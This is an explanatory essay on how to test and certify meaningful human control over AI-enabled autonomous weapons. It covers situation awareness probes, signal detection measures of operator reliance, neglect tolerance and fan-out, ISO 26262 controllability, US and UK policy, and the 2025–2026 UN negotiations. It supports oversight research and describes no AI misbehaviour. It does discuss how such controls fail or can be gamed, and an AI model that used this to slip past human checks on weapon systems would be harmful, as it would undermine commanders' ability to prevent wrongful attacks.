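A project team may name the operator as the person who could have prevented a wrong attack. The team can test whether she really could have by putting trained operators in a simulator and recording what they know, how long they need and what happens when they step in. NATO's six dimensions work well as a list of things to record. Psychologists and engineers developed most of the measures for cockpits, radar rooms, robots and cars before the debate about autonomous weapons began.

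### A test for each dimension

The best-established measure is for *situation understanding*. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed it for fighter pilots in the late 1980s and called it the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter pauses a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens and asks what is there (where are the refugees?), what it means (can the launcher reach our camp from there?) and what will happen next (will the column be on the bridge in five minutes?). The experimenter then compares the operator's answers with the simulator's record. In one of Endsley's air combat simulations, pilots who could report an enemy aircraft during a pause were about three times as likely to shoot it down later, so the answers are related to performance.

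One objection to blanking the screen is that it tests memory, and an operator who doesn't remember where the refugees are may still know exactly where to look. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues therefore left the screen on and timed the answers. Their version may be more useful when an operator has ten seconds per alert, because taking eight seconds to find the refugees is nearly as bad as not knowing about them.

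The experimenter can use the same pauses to test *system understanding*, by asking which sensor produced the label "launcher", how old the image is and what state each aircraft is in. A less direct test is to plant weak evidence. If the operator treats a label based on one smoky thermal image exactly like one based on three clear images, she doesn't understand where the labels come from, even if she can recite the manual.

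To test an operator's *ability to predict behaviour*, the experimenter describes a situation, asks what the aircraft will do, and then runs the simulation to check the answer. The overall score can be misleading. If the aircraft carry on as planned in 40 of 50 situations and do something else in the other 10, someone who always answers "they will carry on" scores 80% without understanding anything. An operator who gets 38 of the 40 ordinary situations and 6 of the 10 unusual ones right scores 88%, but she fails to foresee four of the ten occasions when she might have needed to intervene.

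A test of people who exercise control beforehand has to cover what van Diggelen and colleagues call anticipatory awareness. A team could ask a planner to list every morally important event that might occur, run the exercise, and count how many of the events that occurred were on the list.

*Time* requires two measurements. The time available runs from the alert to the last moment when an intervention would still work. The time needed is how long a trained operator takes to work through NATO's five tasks, from understanding the situation to intervening. The team should first measure the time needed with no deadline, because people under pressure fit their thinking to the time they have. An officer who gets ninety seconds per target will decide in that time, whether or not it is enough.

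Averages can also hide how often operators run out of time. If operators need 40 seconds on average and an alert leaves them 60, the ratio of time available to time needed is 1.5, which looks adequate. But if one operator in ten needs more than 75 seconds, at least one in ten will run out of time. The team should therefore report the share of decisions in which time ran out, and measure it during the busiest minutes, because alerts tend to arrive in bunches.

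To measure *freedom of choice*, a panel of experienced officers can list the reasonable options in a scenario. The team then counts how many of them the operator's screen offers, her orders permit and she has time to complete. If three of ten qualify, the share is 30%. A contractor could easily inflate this number by adding seven ways to adjust the camera, even if the operator still had no "refuse" button. A better check is how often operators refuse in scenarios where the panel agrees that refusing is right. If they refuse less often when headquarters demands a written reason, the difference measures the effect of the reporting rule on their freedom.

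Finally, the *ability to affect the system* can be measured as the share of commands that take effect before the harm occurs. Suppose an armed aircraft flies for four minutes and accepts a new target until ten seconds before impact. If the team tests it by sending commands at random moments, about 96% will work. But far fewer of the commands that matter will work if most reasons to divert the aircraft appear on the final approach, when its camera is close enough to show people beside the target vehicle. The team should also repeat the test with a jammed link.

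### Why a high average can hide a failure

Combining these measures into one score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the brigade's operator scores 0.9 out of 1 for freedom of choice, 0.95 for her ability to affect the system, 0.9 for situation understanding, 0.85 for system understanding and 0.9 for prediction, but only 0.1 for time. Her average is a fairly high 0.77, although she has almost no chance to use her other abilities. A geometric mean, the sixth root of the product of the six scores, is more sensitive to low values, but it is still 0.62.

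A high score on one dimension can't make up for a very low score on another, because a person needs all six for the same decision. Extra time can help an operator whose map is slightly out of date, since she can ask for a new one, but it can't help an operator whose aircraft no longer accepts commands. A sensible rule is to set a minimum for each dimension, fail any system that scores below one of them, and allow trade-offs only above the minimums.

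Averaging over a whole mission causes a similar problem. Suppose each of the six conditions holds in 90% of an operator's decisions. She has full control in 90% of her decisions if the failures all fall on the same ones, 53% (0.9 to the sixth power) if the failures are independent, and only 40% if they never coincide. The six averages are 90% in all three cases, so the team has to check each decision and count those in which all six conditions held.

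No single set of minimums will suit every system. Boardman and McNeish note that the reasons for involving people vary by use and typically include performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. For example, an operator who approves attacks needs to know more about the people nearby than one who keeps a supply convoy on schedule.

### Measuring reliance

The six tests describe the conditions under which a person decides. A team also needs to know what the person does with the machine's advice. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as they should in a given situation. The simplest way to check this is to count how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

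In a hypothetical trial, software proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are real launchers and 20 are water tankers. Two operators judge all of them, and the last row adds an imaginary operator who approves everything.

| | Correct proposals accepted (of 80) | Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| Operator B | 64 | 4 | 80 |
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

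Operator A made the most right decisions of the three, but approved attacks on fourteen water tankers. Operator B approved attacks on four, but made no more right decisions than somebody who never looks at the screen. Counting right decisions obscures this difference because most of the proposals were correct, so anyone who leans towards approval will be right most of the time.

Signal detection theory separates the two things that the total mixes up. Psychologists and engineers developed it in the 1950s, partly from work on radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell correct proposals from wrong ones. *Bias* is how readily the person accepts a proposal of either kind. In the usual notation:

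d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct proposals that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong proposals that the person accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A sensitivity (d′) of zero means the person can't tell correct proposals from wrong ones. A negative bias (c) means the person leans towards accepting proposals, and a positive bias means the person leans towards refusing them.

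Operator A accepted 95% of the correct proposals and 70% of the wrong ones. The z-values are 1.64 and 0.52, which give a sensitivity of 1.12 and a bias of −1.08. Operator B accepted 80% of the correct proposals and 20% of the wrong ones. The z-values are 0.84 and −0.84, which give a sensitivity of 1.68 and a bias of zero. B is better at telling launchers from tankers and less inclined to accept a proposal.

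Bias and low sensitivity have different remedies. If A's commander orders A to be more careful, A's bias may shift to zero while the sensitivity stays at 1.12. A would then accept about 6 wrong proposals rather than 14, but also only 57 correct ones rather than 76. To do better on both counts, A needs clearer images, more time or more training.

A lean towards accepting isn't always a fault, either. The best bias depends on how often the software is right and how bad each kind of mistake is. The theory gives a formula for it:

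c = (1/d′) × ln(odds that a proposal is wrong × cost ratio)

The cost ratio compares the harm of accepting a wrong proposal with the harm of refusing a correct one. Here the odds that a proposal is wrong are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If both mistakes were equally bad, the best bias for somebody with A's sensitivity would be −1.24, close to A's actual figure. A's bias is therefore nearly the best one for someone who thinks attacking a water tanker is no worse than missing a launcher.

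If attacking a tanker is twenty times as bad as rejecting a real launcher, the best bias even for operator B becomes 0.96. B should then accept only about 36 of the 80 correct proposals and at most one of the 20 wrong ones. Few headquarters would welcome an operator who rejected more than half of the real launchers, which may be why they seldom write down how much worse one error is than the other. But anyone who judges an operator by the number of right decisions is already treating the two errors as equally bad.

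These calculations assume that the evidence for correct and wrong proposals follows two normal curves of equal width, which real evidence may not. They also require many wrong proposals. B accepted 4 out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. A team therefore has to plant many errors in the trial, but operators who meet an error every few minutes will probably be more alert than those who meet one a month. The same concern applies to the experiments on automation bias.

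### How long can a system be left alone?

Reliance measures depend on somebody looking at each proposal. An operator supervising six aircraft looks at one while the other five carry on, so she also needs to know how long she can safely ignore each of them.

In the early 2000s, Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and Jacob Crandall, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used the term *neglect tolerance* for the time a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an agreed threshold. To measure it, an experimenter gives a robot a task, leaves it unattended and records how its performance declines. The experimenter also measures the *interaction time*, the time a person needs to bring the robot back up to standard.

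The two figures give an estimate of how many robots one person can manage, which is known as *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect tolerance ÷ interaction time + 1

If an aircraft can fly alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can serve five others while it flies, so her fan-out, the number of aircraft she can manage, is six. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the aircraft need attention one at a time and that she notices at once when one does. Mary Cummings and her colleagues, who studied operators of uncrewed aircraft, later added the time a vehicle spends waiting for the operator. If each aircraft waits two minutes on average, each of the others takes up four of the ten minutes instead of two. The fan-out falls to 3.5, so the operator can manage three aircraft.

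The fan-out formula also covers only one operator. In a crew, operators pass aircraft to each other and sometimes each assume that somebody else is watching. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper on crews that control several drones, calls for "distributed metrics of teaming, coordination, and readiness" to keep such crews under adequate oversight. Two crews with the same total fan-out could differ greatly in how often an aircraft that needed attention had nobody watching it.

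#### Ethical neglect tolerance

Ordinary neglect tolerance concerns how well the machine does its task. An aircraft might search the valley efficiently for an hour while its risk of unlawfully harming someone keeps rising. Christopher Miller of HFM-330 has proposed an *ethical neglect tolerance*, which is roughly how long people can leave a system alone before the risk that it does something ethically unacceptable exceeds the level they have agreed to tolerate.

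The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Suppose an aircraft has a constant chance of 0.0005 per minute of starting a wrongful attack, and the commander accepts a 1% risk between one check and the next. The chance of at least one such event in *t* minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−0.0005t)

If P is 0.01, *t* is −ln(0.99) ÷ 0.0005, or about 20 minutes. If the brigade's move from the open valley into a town multiplies the rate by five, to 0.0025 per minute, the interval falls to about 4 minutes. An operator who keeps to her 20-minute routine in the town runs a risk of nearly 5% each time.

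The calculation is based on a constant rate, which means that the aircraft is no more likely to go wrong in the nineteenth minute than in the first, its surroundings stay the same, and nothing it has already done affects what it does next. This simplifies the arithmetic but conflicts with the reason for checking, because if the risk is the same in every minute, looking at the aircraft every twenty minutes doesn't reduce it. Over an eight-hour patrol, with 24 intervals, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 21% with or without the checks.

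Checking helps only if the danger builds up in a way that a person can see and correct. For example, the road may have been empty when the operator last looked, but the chance that somebody has since walked onto it grows with time. Suppose the risk per minute starts at zero after each check and climbs steadily, reaching 0.001 after twenty minutes. The total risk over those twenty minutes is again about 1%. If the operator waits forty minutes, the total is about 4%, rather than the 2% that a constant rate would give. Checking on time therefore reduces the risk, and checking late is more dangerous than a constant rate would suggest.

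Estimating the rate is harder. If a team flies for *T* hours and sees no harmful event, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.0005 per minute, the team needs 100 hours without an event. That is feasible, but at that rate the illustrative aircraft would start a wrongful attack every 33 hours on average, and no responsible army would field it. To show a rate no higher than one in 10,000 hours, the team would need 30,000 hours without an event, or nearly three and a half years of continuous flight. It would then have to repeat the test for the town, for snow and for each major software change.

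Simulators can supply more hours if the simulated harms resemble the real ones. Teams can also count near misses, such as an aircraft selecting a wrong target and then abandoning it, which are much more common than attacks. But to estimate actual harm from that count, teams need to know how many near misses occur for each harm, and an enemy who learns what fools the software can quickly change that ratio.

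### What car makers mean by controllability

Car makers have a way to give credit for human control without estimating everything to several decimal places. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, first appeared in 2011. It covers the hazards that arise when such a system malfunctions. For each hazard, engineers rate *controllability*, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time. In class C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid it. In C2, at least 90% can. In C3, fewer than 90% can. (There is also a class C0, for faults that are controllable in general.)

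Engineers combine this with *severity*, which runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones, and *exposure*, which runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The three ratings determine how strictly the makers must design and test the part, on a scale from A to D. The standard sets out the levels in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

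If a steering column locks at motorway speed, the crash could be fatal (severity 3), cars are often on motorways (exposure 4) and most drivers couldn't cope (controllability 3). The total is 10, so the steering must meet level D. If a backup system lets 95% of drivers stop safely, the controllability score drops to 2 and the requirement drops to level C.

Several features of this method would carry over well to military systems. Engineers get credit for a driver only to the extent that ordinary drivers can actually avoid the harm. They rate each hazard in each situation, rather than the car as a whole. Where people can't cope, the makers have to build a more reliable machine instead of relying on the driver. An army following this method could not count the officer who checks forty targets an hour as a safeguard until it had shown that officers like him do catch wrong targets at that pace.

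The method can require testing many operators. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of operators can cope, a team must test 29 operators and see no failures. Showing this for at least 99% takes 299 operators without a failure, which may be more trained operators than an army has for a new weapon.

Other parts of the standard suit weapons poorly. It concerns malfunctions, but a weapon can kill the wrong people while working as designed. It also counts the reactions of anyone in danger, such as a pedestrian who jumps aside, but a weapon shouldn't get a better rating because villagers can run away. The exposure rating fits even less well. A fatal hazard that people can't control but that arises only in very rare situations gets a total of 7, and so only level A. Refugees on the valley road might be such a rare situation, but the brigade owes them the same duty however seldom they come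 that way. An enemy can also make the situation common by parking the launchers next to the road.

So an army could adopt the controllability classes without lowering ratings for rarity. It would rate each harmful effect by the share of trained operators who prevent it in realistic trials, and require stronger technical limits where that share is low.

### Which measures have soldiers tried?

Of the measures above, the pause-and-ask test has the best military record, since Endsley developed and tested it with experienced fighter pilots. However, it measures a pilot's grasp of the situation, which is only one of the six dimensions of control, and the pilots were flying their own aircraft rather than supervising software. Signal detection theory is supported by decades of laboratory work, much of it on tasks that resemble a soldier's, but it was not designed to show whether a commander has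 moral control over a weapon. Researchers developed neglect tolerance and fan-out largely with robots and simulations in university laboratories.

Measures designed specifically for meaningful control are much less mature. In the Dutch trial with the robot dog, for instance, soldiers reported whether they felt in control. Researchers would have to validate these answers against another measure, such as how often the soldiers stopped a robot that was about to act incorrectly, but the trial was too early and too small for that.

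NATO's symposium on human control, which drew 180 participants from 28 countries, ended with a call to "develop robust evaluation metrics" for it. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the 17 approaches in HFM-330's later report include metrics for situational awareness, but the group warns that there is no universal solution. The report also includes a "holistic bowtie model" that links the individual level with those of the system, the organisation and society. Nearly all the established measures apply to the individual level, where a person can be tested in a simulator. It is much less clear how to measure whether a headquarters or a ministry is in control.

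### Can trust be a number?

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for the same symposium, Chiou and Lee argue that much of this research starts from too narrow a view. Studies of supervisory control usually focus on signal detection performance. They treat the operator as an information processor with limited capacity, so they try to correct poor performance by improving the information or its timing. Chiou and Lee accept that this works in well-defined tasks. But they argue that in complex tasks people never have all the information, and would sometimes face a hard choice even if they did. Too many options and too much data can also tire people until they hand both the work and the feeling of responsibility to the machine.

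On this view, information alone cannot calibrate trust, because trust also depends on how the operator and the software interact over time. A count of accepted and rejected proposals does not measure that interaction. Two operators with identical scores may differ in whether they would notice the software starting to behave oddly, or would report it.

Chiou and Lee propose to measure *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. In a pilot project supported by the US Defense Department's AI office, they and their colleagues listed 15 known problems between people and machines and grouped them under five criteria. *Ability* covers whether the machine has the resources for its task and gives timely warning when it doesn't. To be *human-centered*, the machine should notice when a person misses a signal. *Collaboration* requires a clear division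 of work. *Contextualization* requires the machine to follow changes in its surroundings and in its own capabilities, and *prioritization* requires it to put shared goals first.

To check whether the list covered the right topics, they searched four databases, which returned 2,981 titles, and prioritized 315 highly relevant ones for full review. They report substantial support for all five criteria. They had not yet turned the list into a scoring rubric and tested it with participants, so nobody knew whether two assessors would give the same machine the same score, or whether a high score would correlate with better decisions.

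The prioritization criterion may also conflict with the operator's control. Under it, the machine should follow shared goals, such as the commander's, even where they conflict with the operator's. That could stop an operator from straying off task. But if headquarters wants every launcher destroyed by nightfall and the operator wants to wait for refugees to pass, a machine that scores well on this criterion might continue against her wishes. Responsivity measures whether the machine works well for the organisation, so a high score doesn't show that a particular person can stop it.

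More generally, people can meet a numerical target, and so produce excellent records, without having any more control. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. If regulations require sixty seconds of review for each military target, an officer can decide to approve it after five seconds and wait for the rest of the minute to pass. If an army worried about automation bias expects officers to refuse at least one proposal in twenty, they can meet that quota without judging the proposals any more carefully.

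Testers can measure things that are difficult to fake. For example, they can plant wrong proposals in an exercise without saying how many or where, and change them each time. To pass, an officer must find and reject them, which requires time, knowledge and the power to refuse. But he knows he is in an exercise, and may look harder than he would in the third month of a war. Planting false targets in a real operation would test him under real conditions, but any he missed could get somebody killed.

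A low score is stronger evidence that operators lack control than a high score is that they have it. If trained operators need forty seconds and get ten, they don't have control, however "meaningful" is defined. If they get a minute and catch every planted error, they probably had control in that scenario, on that day, with that version of the software. A buyer can therefore safely reject a system because of a low score, but needs more than a high score to accept one.

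## What must be shown before a system is fielded?

Even after a good score in the simulator, somebody has to decide whether to field the system, which means giving it to troops for real operations. Governments have written rules for that decision. Most of these rules specify what a project must examine and whose approval it needs, but they rarely specify how good the results have to be.

### The American directive

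The main US rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". In November 2026 the news agency AFP still gave that phrase as the American position, in *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, published by Gulf News.

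The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people read the phrase that way. A commander can exercise the judgment earlier, by deciding to switch the weapon on in a certain place for a certain time.

Designers must build an interface that trained operators readily understand and that shows the system's state, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for input. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The armed services must supply doctrine and training.

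Senior Pentagon officials must also approve a new autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions from this review include weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against fast or massed attacks while an operator supervises, although the testing rules still apply to them. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. How often officials use that waiver may matter more than the directive's wording. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described an American push for fully autonomous AI-guided weapons and a senior special operations officer's warning that troops must be careful about where such weapons deliver violence.

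### Britain's policy

In its June 2022 policy, which Boardman and McNeish quote, the British Ministry of Defence opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The amount of control may vary with the system and its surroundings, but people must always be able to exercise judgement over the outcome. The ministry must also explain how people control a system and where that control ends.

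"Involvement" is broader than "control". An engineer who chooses training images is involved in every later attack, though she can't prevent any particular one. A policy requiring human involvement throughout a weapon's life therefore covers decisions that a rule about the operator would miss. But a ministry could satisfy it with a lot of involvement early on and very little at the end.

In November 2024 the ministry added Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a rulebook for the whole of British defence. It turns the 2022 principles into duties. Project teams must assess ethical risks, make named people responsible, and plan how the people and the AI will work together. From the first plans until the system leaves service, they must also gather evidence that it is dependable. Riskier projects need more senior approval.

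There is pressure to loosen these rules. In June 2026 Semafor, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets. One of them said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The report relied on unnamed officials and described only a discussion. In September British diplomats in Geneva still supported legal reviews and training for everyone in the chain of command, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). But Britain could keep both and still drop the rule about targets, because a weapon that chooses whom to attack can pass a legal review and have well-trained operators.

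### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They can answer these questions for a rifle from the design of the bullet and a table of ranges. If software picks the targets, they need to know how often it mistakes a water tanker for a rocket launcher in different lighting, and only testers can supply those figures. The reviewers need to tell the testers early on which mistakes matter, or the testers will spend the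 budget measuring the wrong ones.

A review approves a weapon for its expected use, so a gun that is lawful in open water may need another review before a crew uses it in a harbour. States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, so it is hard to know how strict the reviews are. Ukraine's delegate pointed out in Geneva that some members of the protocol have no review procedure, while some states outside it have effective ones. He called the reviews an emerging legal standard.

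### What the UN text asks for

Since 2024 a UN expert group has tried to agree on elements of an international instrument. Its draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was specific about testing. (GGE stands for Group of Governmental Experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To secure this, states should limit what types of target a weapon may attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. They should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission. Before deployment, states should review the weapon's legality, test it, including in realistic simulations, train its operators and commanders, and reduce automation bias. They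 should also provide understandable interfaces.

All of these use the verb "should". In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked states to turn the text into a legally binding instrument.

In the last week of the talks, delegations argued over the wording on simulations. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the simulations to be "realistic". Ukraine reasoned that human control varies with circumstances, so a simulation has to reproduce the actual conditions of use. Britain suggested "when necessary, within simulations", because a project might establish a weapon's performance in some other way. Britain's wording is reasonable if the project has plenty of data from live trials, but it would let the project decide for itself when a simulation was necessary.

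They also disagreed about "traceable". Philosophers of meaningful human control use tracing to mean linking a weapon's behaviour back to a person who understands it. Britain's delegate explained that in AI the word generally means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind an output. A weapon that logged every calculation could be traceable in this second sense even if nobody was responsible for what it did.

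The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states kept a description of the weapons, the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on weapons that can't comply. After Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, they removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to ethical considerations and to design and development. Testers would have found the removed terms useful, even without numbers attached, because asking how predictable a weapon has to be gives an engineer more to start from than "control" alone.

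In the United Nations transcript of the last day, the group's chair explained that a weapon fits the group's description because of what it is *capable* of, whatever its designers intended. By this reading, a gun with an automatic mode would fit even on days when the crew approves each shot. He also distinguished a class of targets from a group that soldiers have picked out themselves. Under that distinction, a weapon ordered to attack any launcher in the valley would still fit the description, because the weapon determines which vehicles qualify. A weapon ordered to attack one formation that the brigade has identified might no longer fit it.

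The paragraph on legal reviews used "must" by then, but Türkiye's delegate then said her country understood it to mean that each state would conduct reviews only according to its existing obligations. Türkiye is not a party to the protocol that contains Article 36. She also said that references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", which seems a fair question about a text that comes with such statements.

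#### The November decision

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 that were parties to the convention, more than half of the convention's parties. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* reports that a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations had passed in October by 163 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority can't overrule the states that object.

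The conference ended in a compromise early on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

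Little has changed for a team that wants to field a weapon in 2027. No treaty specifies what it must prove about human control, and none could until after the two years are up. The team has its own country's rules to go by, along with the existing laws of war and a UN text that its government may read as narrowly as Türkiye does.

### How testers look for failures

The project can check whether its operator can stop an attack by analysing the software mathematically, simulating the mission or testing the weapon outdoors. Each method misses problems that another can find.

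**Formal methods** are mathematical techniques for proving that a design always obeys a rule. In one of them, model checking, engineers describe the system as a set of states (such as searching, tracking, waiting for approval, attacking and breaking off) and the events that move it from one to another. They then write a rule, for example that after an abort the aircraft never attacks without a fresh approval. A program checks every possible order of events for one that breaks the rule.

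It might find a case in which the operator approves an attack, but the radio delays her message. She changes her mind and sends an abort, which arrives first. The aircraft isn't attacking anything, so it ignores the abort. When the old approval arrives, the aircraft attacks. Testers could fly for years without meeting this sequence. Once they know about it, they can number the messages and make the aircraft discard any approval older than the latest abort.

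Such a proof covers the engineers' model of the system. It can guarantee that the abort will work if the operator sends it, provided the real radio and software behave like the model. It can't show that she will notice the refugees and send the abort. It also can't establish that the vehicle is a launcher, because nobody can write an exact mathematical rule for what a launcher looks like through smoke.

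**Simulation** lets testers run the valley scenario ten thousand times overnight with different weather, traffic and jamming, and include events too dangerous to stage. Using a real operator is much slower, because she needs ten minutes for a ten-minute scenario and can complete at most 48 in an eight-hour day without a break. Teams therefore use simulated operators for most runs. If the simulated operator always answers in twelve seconds, the team won't learn what happens when a real one is on the telephone and answers late.

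**Live trials** expose the system to real dust, heat and radio interference, but they are expensive, so testers run few of them. After ten flights without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the system fails on no more than about one flight in four. Safety officers also keep civilians well away, so the trials leave out the people whose presence makes control important. The best use of live trials may be to check the simulator. Testers can recreate each flight in the simulator and compare the results. If they differ, testers have reason to doubt the ten thousand simulated runs as well.

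#### Why the operator has to be in the test

Testing a machine alone doesn't show how well it will perform with its operator, though engineers often prefer such tests because the results are easier to repeat. Suppose software classifies 950 of 1,000 objects correctly. An operator then corrects 30 of its 50 mistakes but wrongly overrules it on 40 other objects. Together they get 940 right, which is fewer than the software alone. They may still be the better choice if the 30 mistakes would have led to attacks on civilians and the 40 wrong overrulings only caused delays. A buyer can't learn from the software's score alone that the operator lowers the total or that the operator prevents the more serious errors.

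An intervention can also cause harm itself. If the operator diverts a munition ten seconds before impact, it still has to come down somewhere, and a test that ends when she presses the button won't show where. Testers should track the munition after each abort until it lands. They should also have the operator take over at awkward moments, such as halfway through a turn, because she is likely to need to take over at such moments in real use.

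Boardman and McNeish also expect that acceptance tests for many of the sample requirements from NATO's research group will involve users in a live or simulated setting, with measures for both the user and the system. They add that testers should examine each system together with the systems it connects to, because people can control every system separately and still lose control of the whole. For example, two consoles at neighbouring bases might each pass their own tests, but when one operator marks a radar track as "possible" and the software passes it to the other base, the second operator might assume that someone has already checked it.

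### Certify the team instead?

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that meaningful human control doesn't exist at the tactical level, where a person decides on a single attack. The operator relies on sensor data that usually can't be checked, and has to act while tired or under fire. Requiring the operator to approve the attack therefore doesn't add much control. In the title of a 2019 article, Cummings asks whether the goal should be meaningful human control or meaningful human *certification*.

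On this view, real control lies with the people who decide beforehand what the weapon is for and how it works. They should have to show through rigorous testing that the human-machine team performs well enough in a particular context, and the army should use the team only in that context. Aviation is somewhat similar, in that regulators certify a type of aircraft and a pilot needs a qualification for that type before flying passengers in it.

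A certificate for the brigade might cover two operators who have passed a certain course, using version 4.2 of the software to operate up to six aircraft in open country, by day, with a radio delay of less than a second. It would be void in the town or at night. An inspector can check these conditions, and they are more informative than a statement that a human is in the loop.

The argument goes too far if it applies to every tactical decision. Cummings's description fits a sailor under missile attack much better than an operator whose aircraft can circle a parked launcher for twenty minutes, because the operator has time to look, ask questions and refuse to strike.

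The law also requires a commander to judge whether the civilian harm expected from a particular attack would be excessive compared with its military advantage, and earlier testing can't replace that judgment. Tests can establish that a team rarely attacks the wrong vehicle, but not whether destroying the right one on a given day justifies the risk to the people beside it. Certification could therefore replace the empty approval of fast attacks, where there is no time for judgment anyway, but a slower attack still needs someone to examine the circumstances at the time.

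### When a certificate expires

The usual reply to Cummings is that a certificate describes the team on the day of the test, and the team changes. Operators leave, and their replacements have learned different habits. A contractor updates the software. The enemy studies the weapon and discovers that it overlooks launchers under a certain kind of netting.

An army can respond by testing continuously. Each time something on the certificate changes, testers rerun the old scenarios to check that what used to work still does, which is called regression testing, and add scenarios for whatever is new. If the change affects what operators see or what they expect the machine to do, the operators have to take part again. Directive 3000.09 already requires regression testing after changes to a weapon's software, with further tests of any new operating states. Boardman and McNeish want rapid testing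 whenever a system is retrained or adapted, if necessary in the field. They consider it necessary to reassess human control during an operation, though they admit this will be difficult.

Lawyers face the same kind of problem, since they can't repeat the whole legal review for every spelling correction. The UN draft of December 2025 called for a new review after changes with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain preferred "material", which it called more familiar in legal reviews, and Mozambique also wanted a test of material effect. Neither word helps much with a neural network. Engineers who retrain one to recognise launchers in snow usually can't tell by reading the new version whether it has become worse at recognising ambulances in rain. A rule that requires tests only after material changes is therefore circular, because engineers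 have to test the network to learn whether a change was material. It would be better to run the automated tests after every change and use the results to decide whether operators and lawyers need to be involved again.

#### Systems that learn in the field

All of this assumes that changes come one at a time and that someone knows about them. A system that keeps learning after deployment meets neither condition. Suppose a full retest consists of 300 twenty-minute scenarios with an operator at the console, or 100 hours of testing. If the software learns from each day's flights and changes every night, the version tested will be several versions out of date by the time the test ends. If each of the six aircraft learns separately, there will soon be six versions, and the operator will have to remember how each one behaves.

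Learning can make software more accurate and still worsen the results of the team that uses it. The computer scientist Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in 2019 in experiments on updates to software that advises people. Users learn where the software tends to be wrong and check it there. An update may remove most of those mistakes but introduce a few where users no longer check. A test of the software's accuracy alone would pass such an update even if the team's results fell.

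The simplest remedy is to forbid learning during a mission. The aircraft record what they see, engineers retrain the software at home, and the brigade receives a new version only after it has passed its tests. Meanwhile, a candidate version can run in the background on real flights, without control of the weapon, so that engineers can compare its choices with the approved version's. But retesting delays updates. If the enemy changes his camouflage netting every week and the retest takes a month, the brigade will always be using software that he has already learned to fool, and its commander will want to skip the test. Preparing the test scenarios and operators in advance can shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

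### A lookout at 61%

A scenario from NATO's work on human control shows what a test plan might contain. Software defending a base estimates the probability that an approaching object is a threat. It engages the object automatically if the probability is above 70%, and requires a person to confirm the threat if the probability is from 5% to 70%. In the scenario, a lookout wrongly confirms that an object rated at 61% is a threat.

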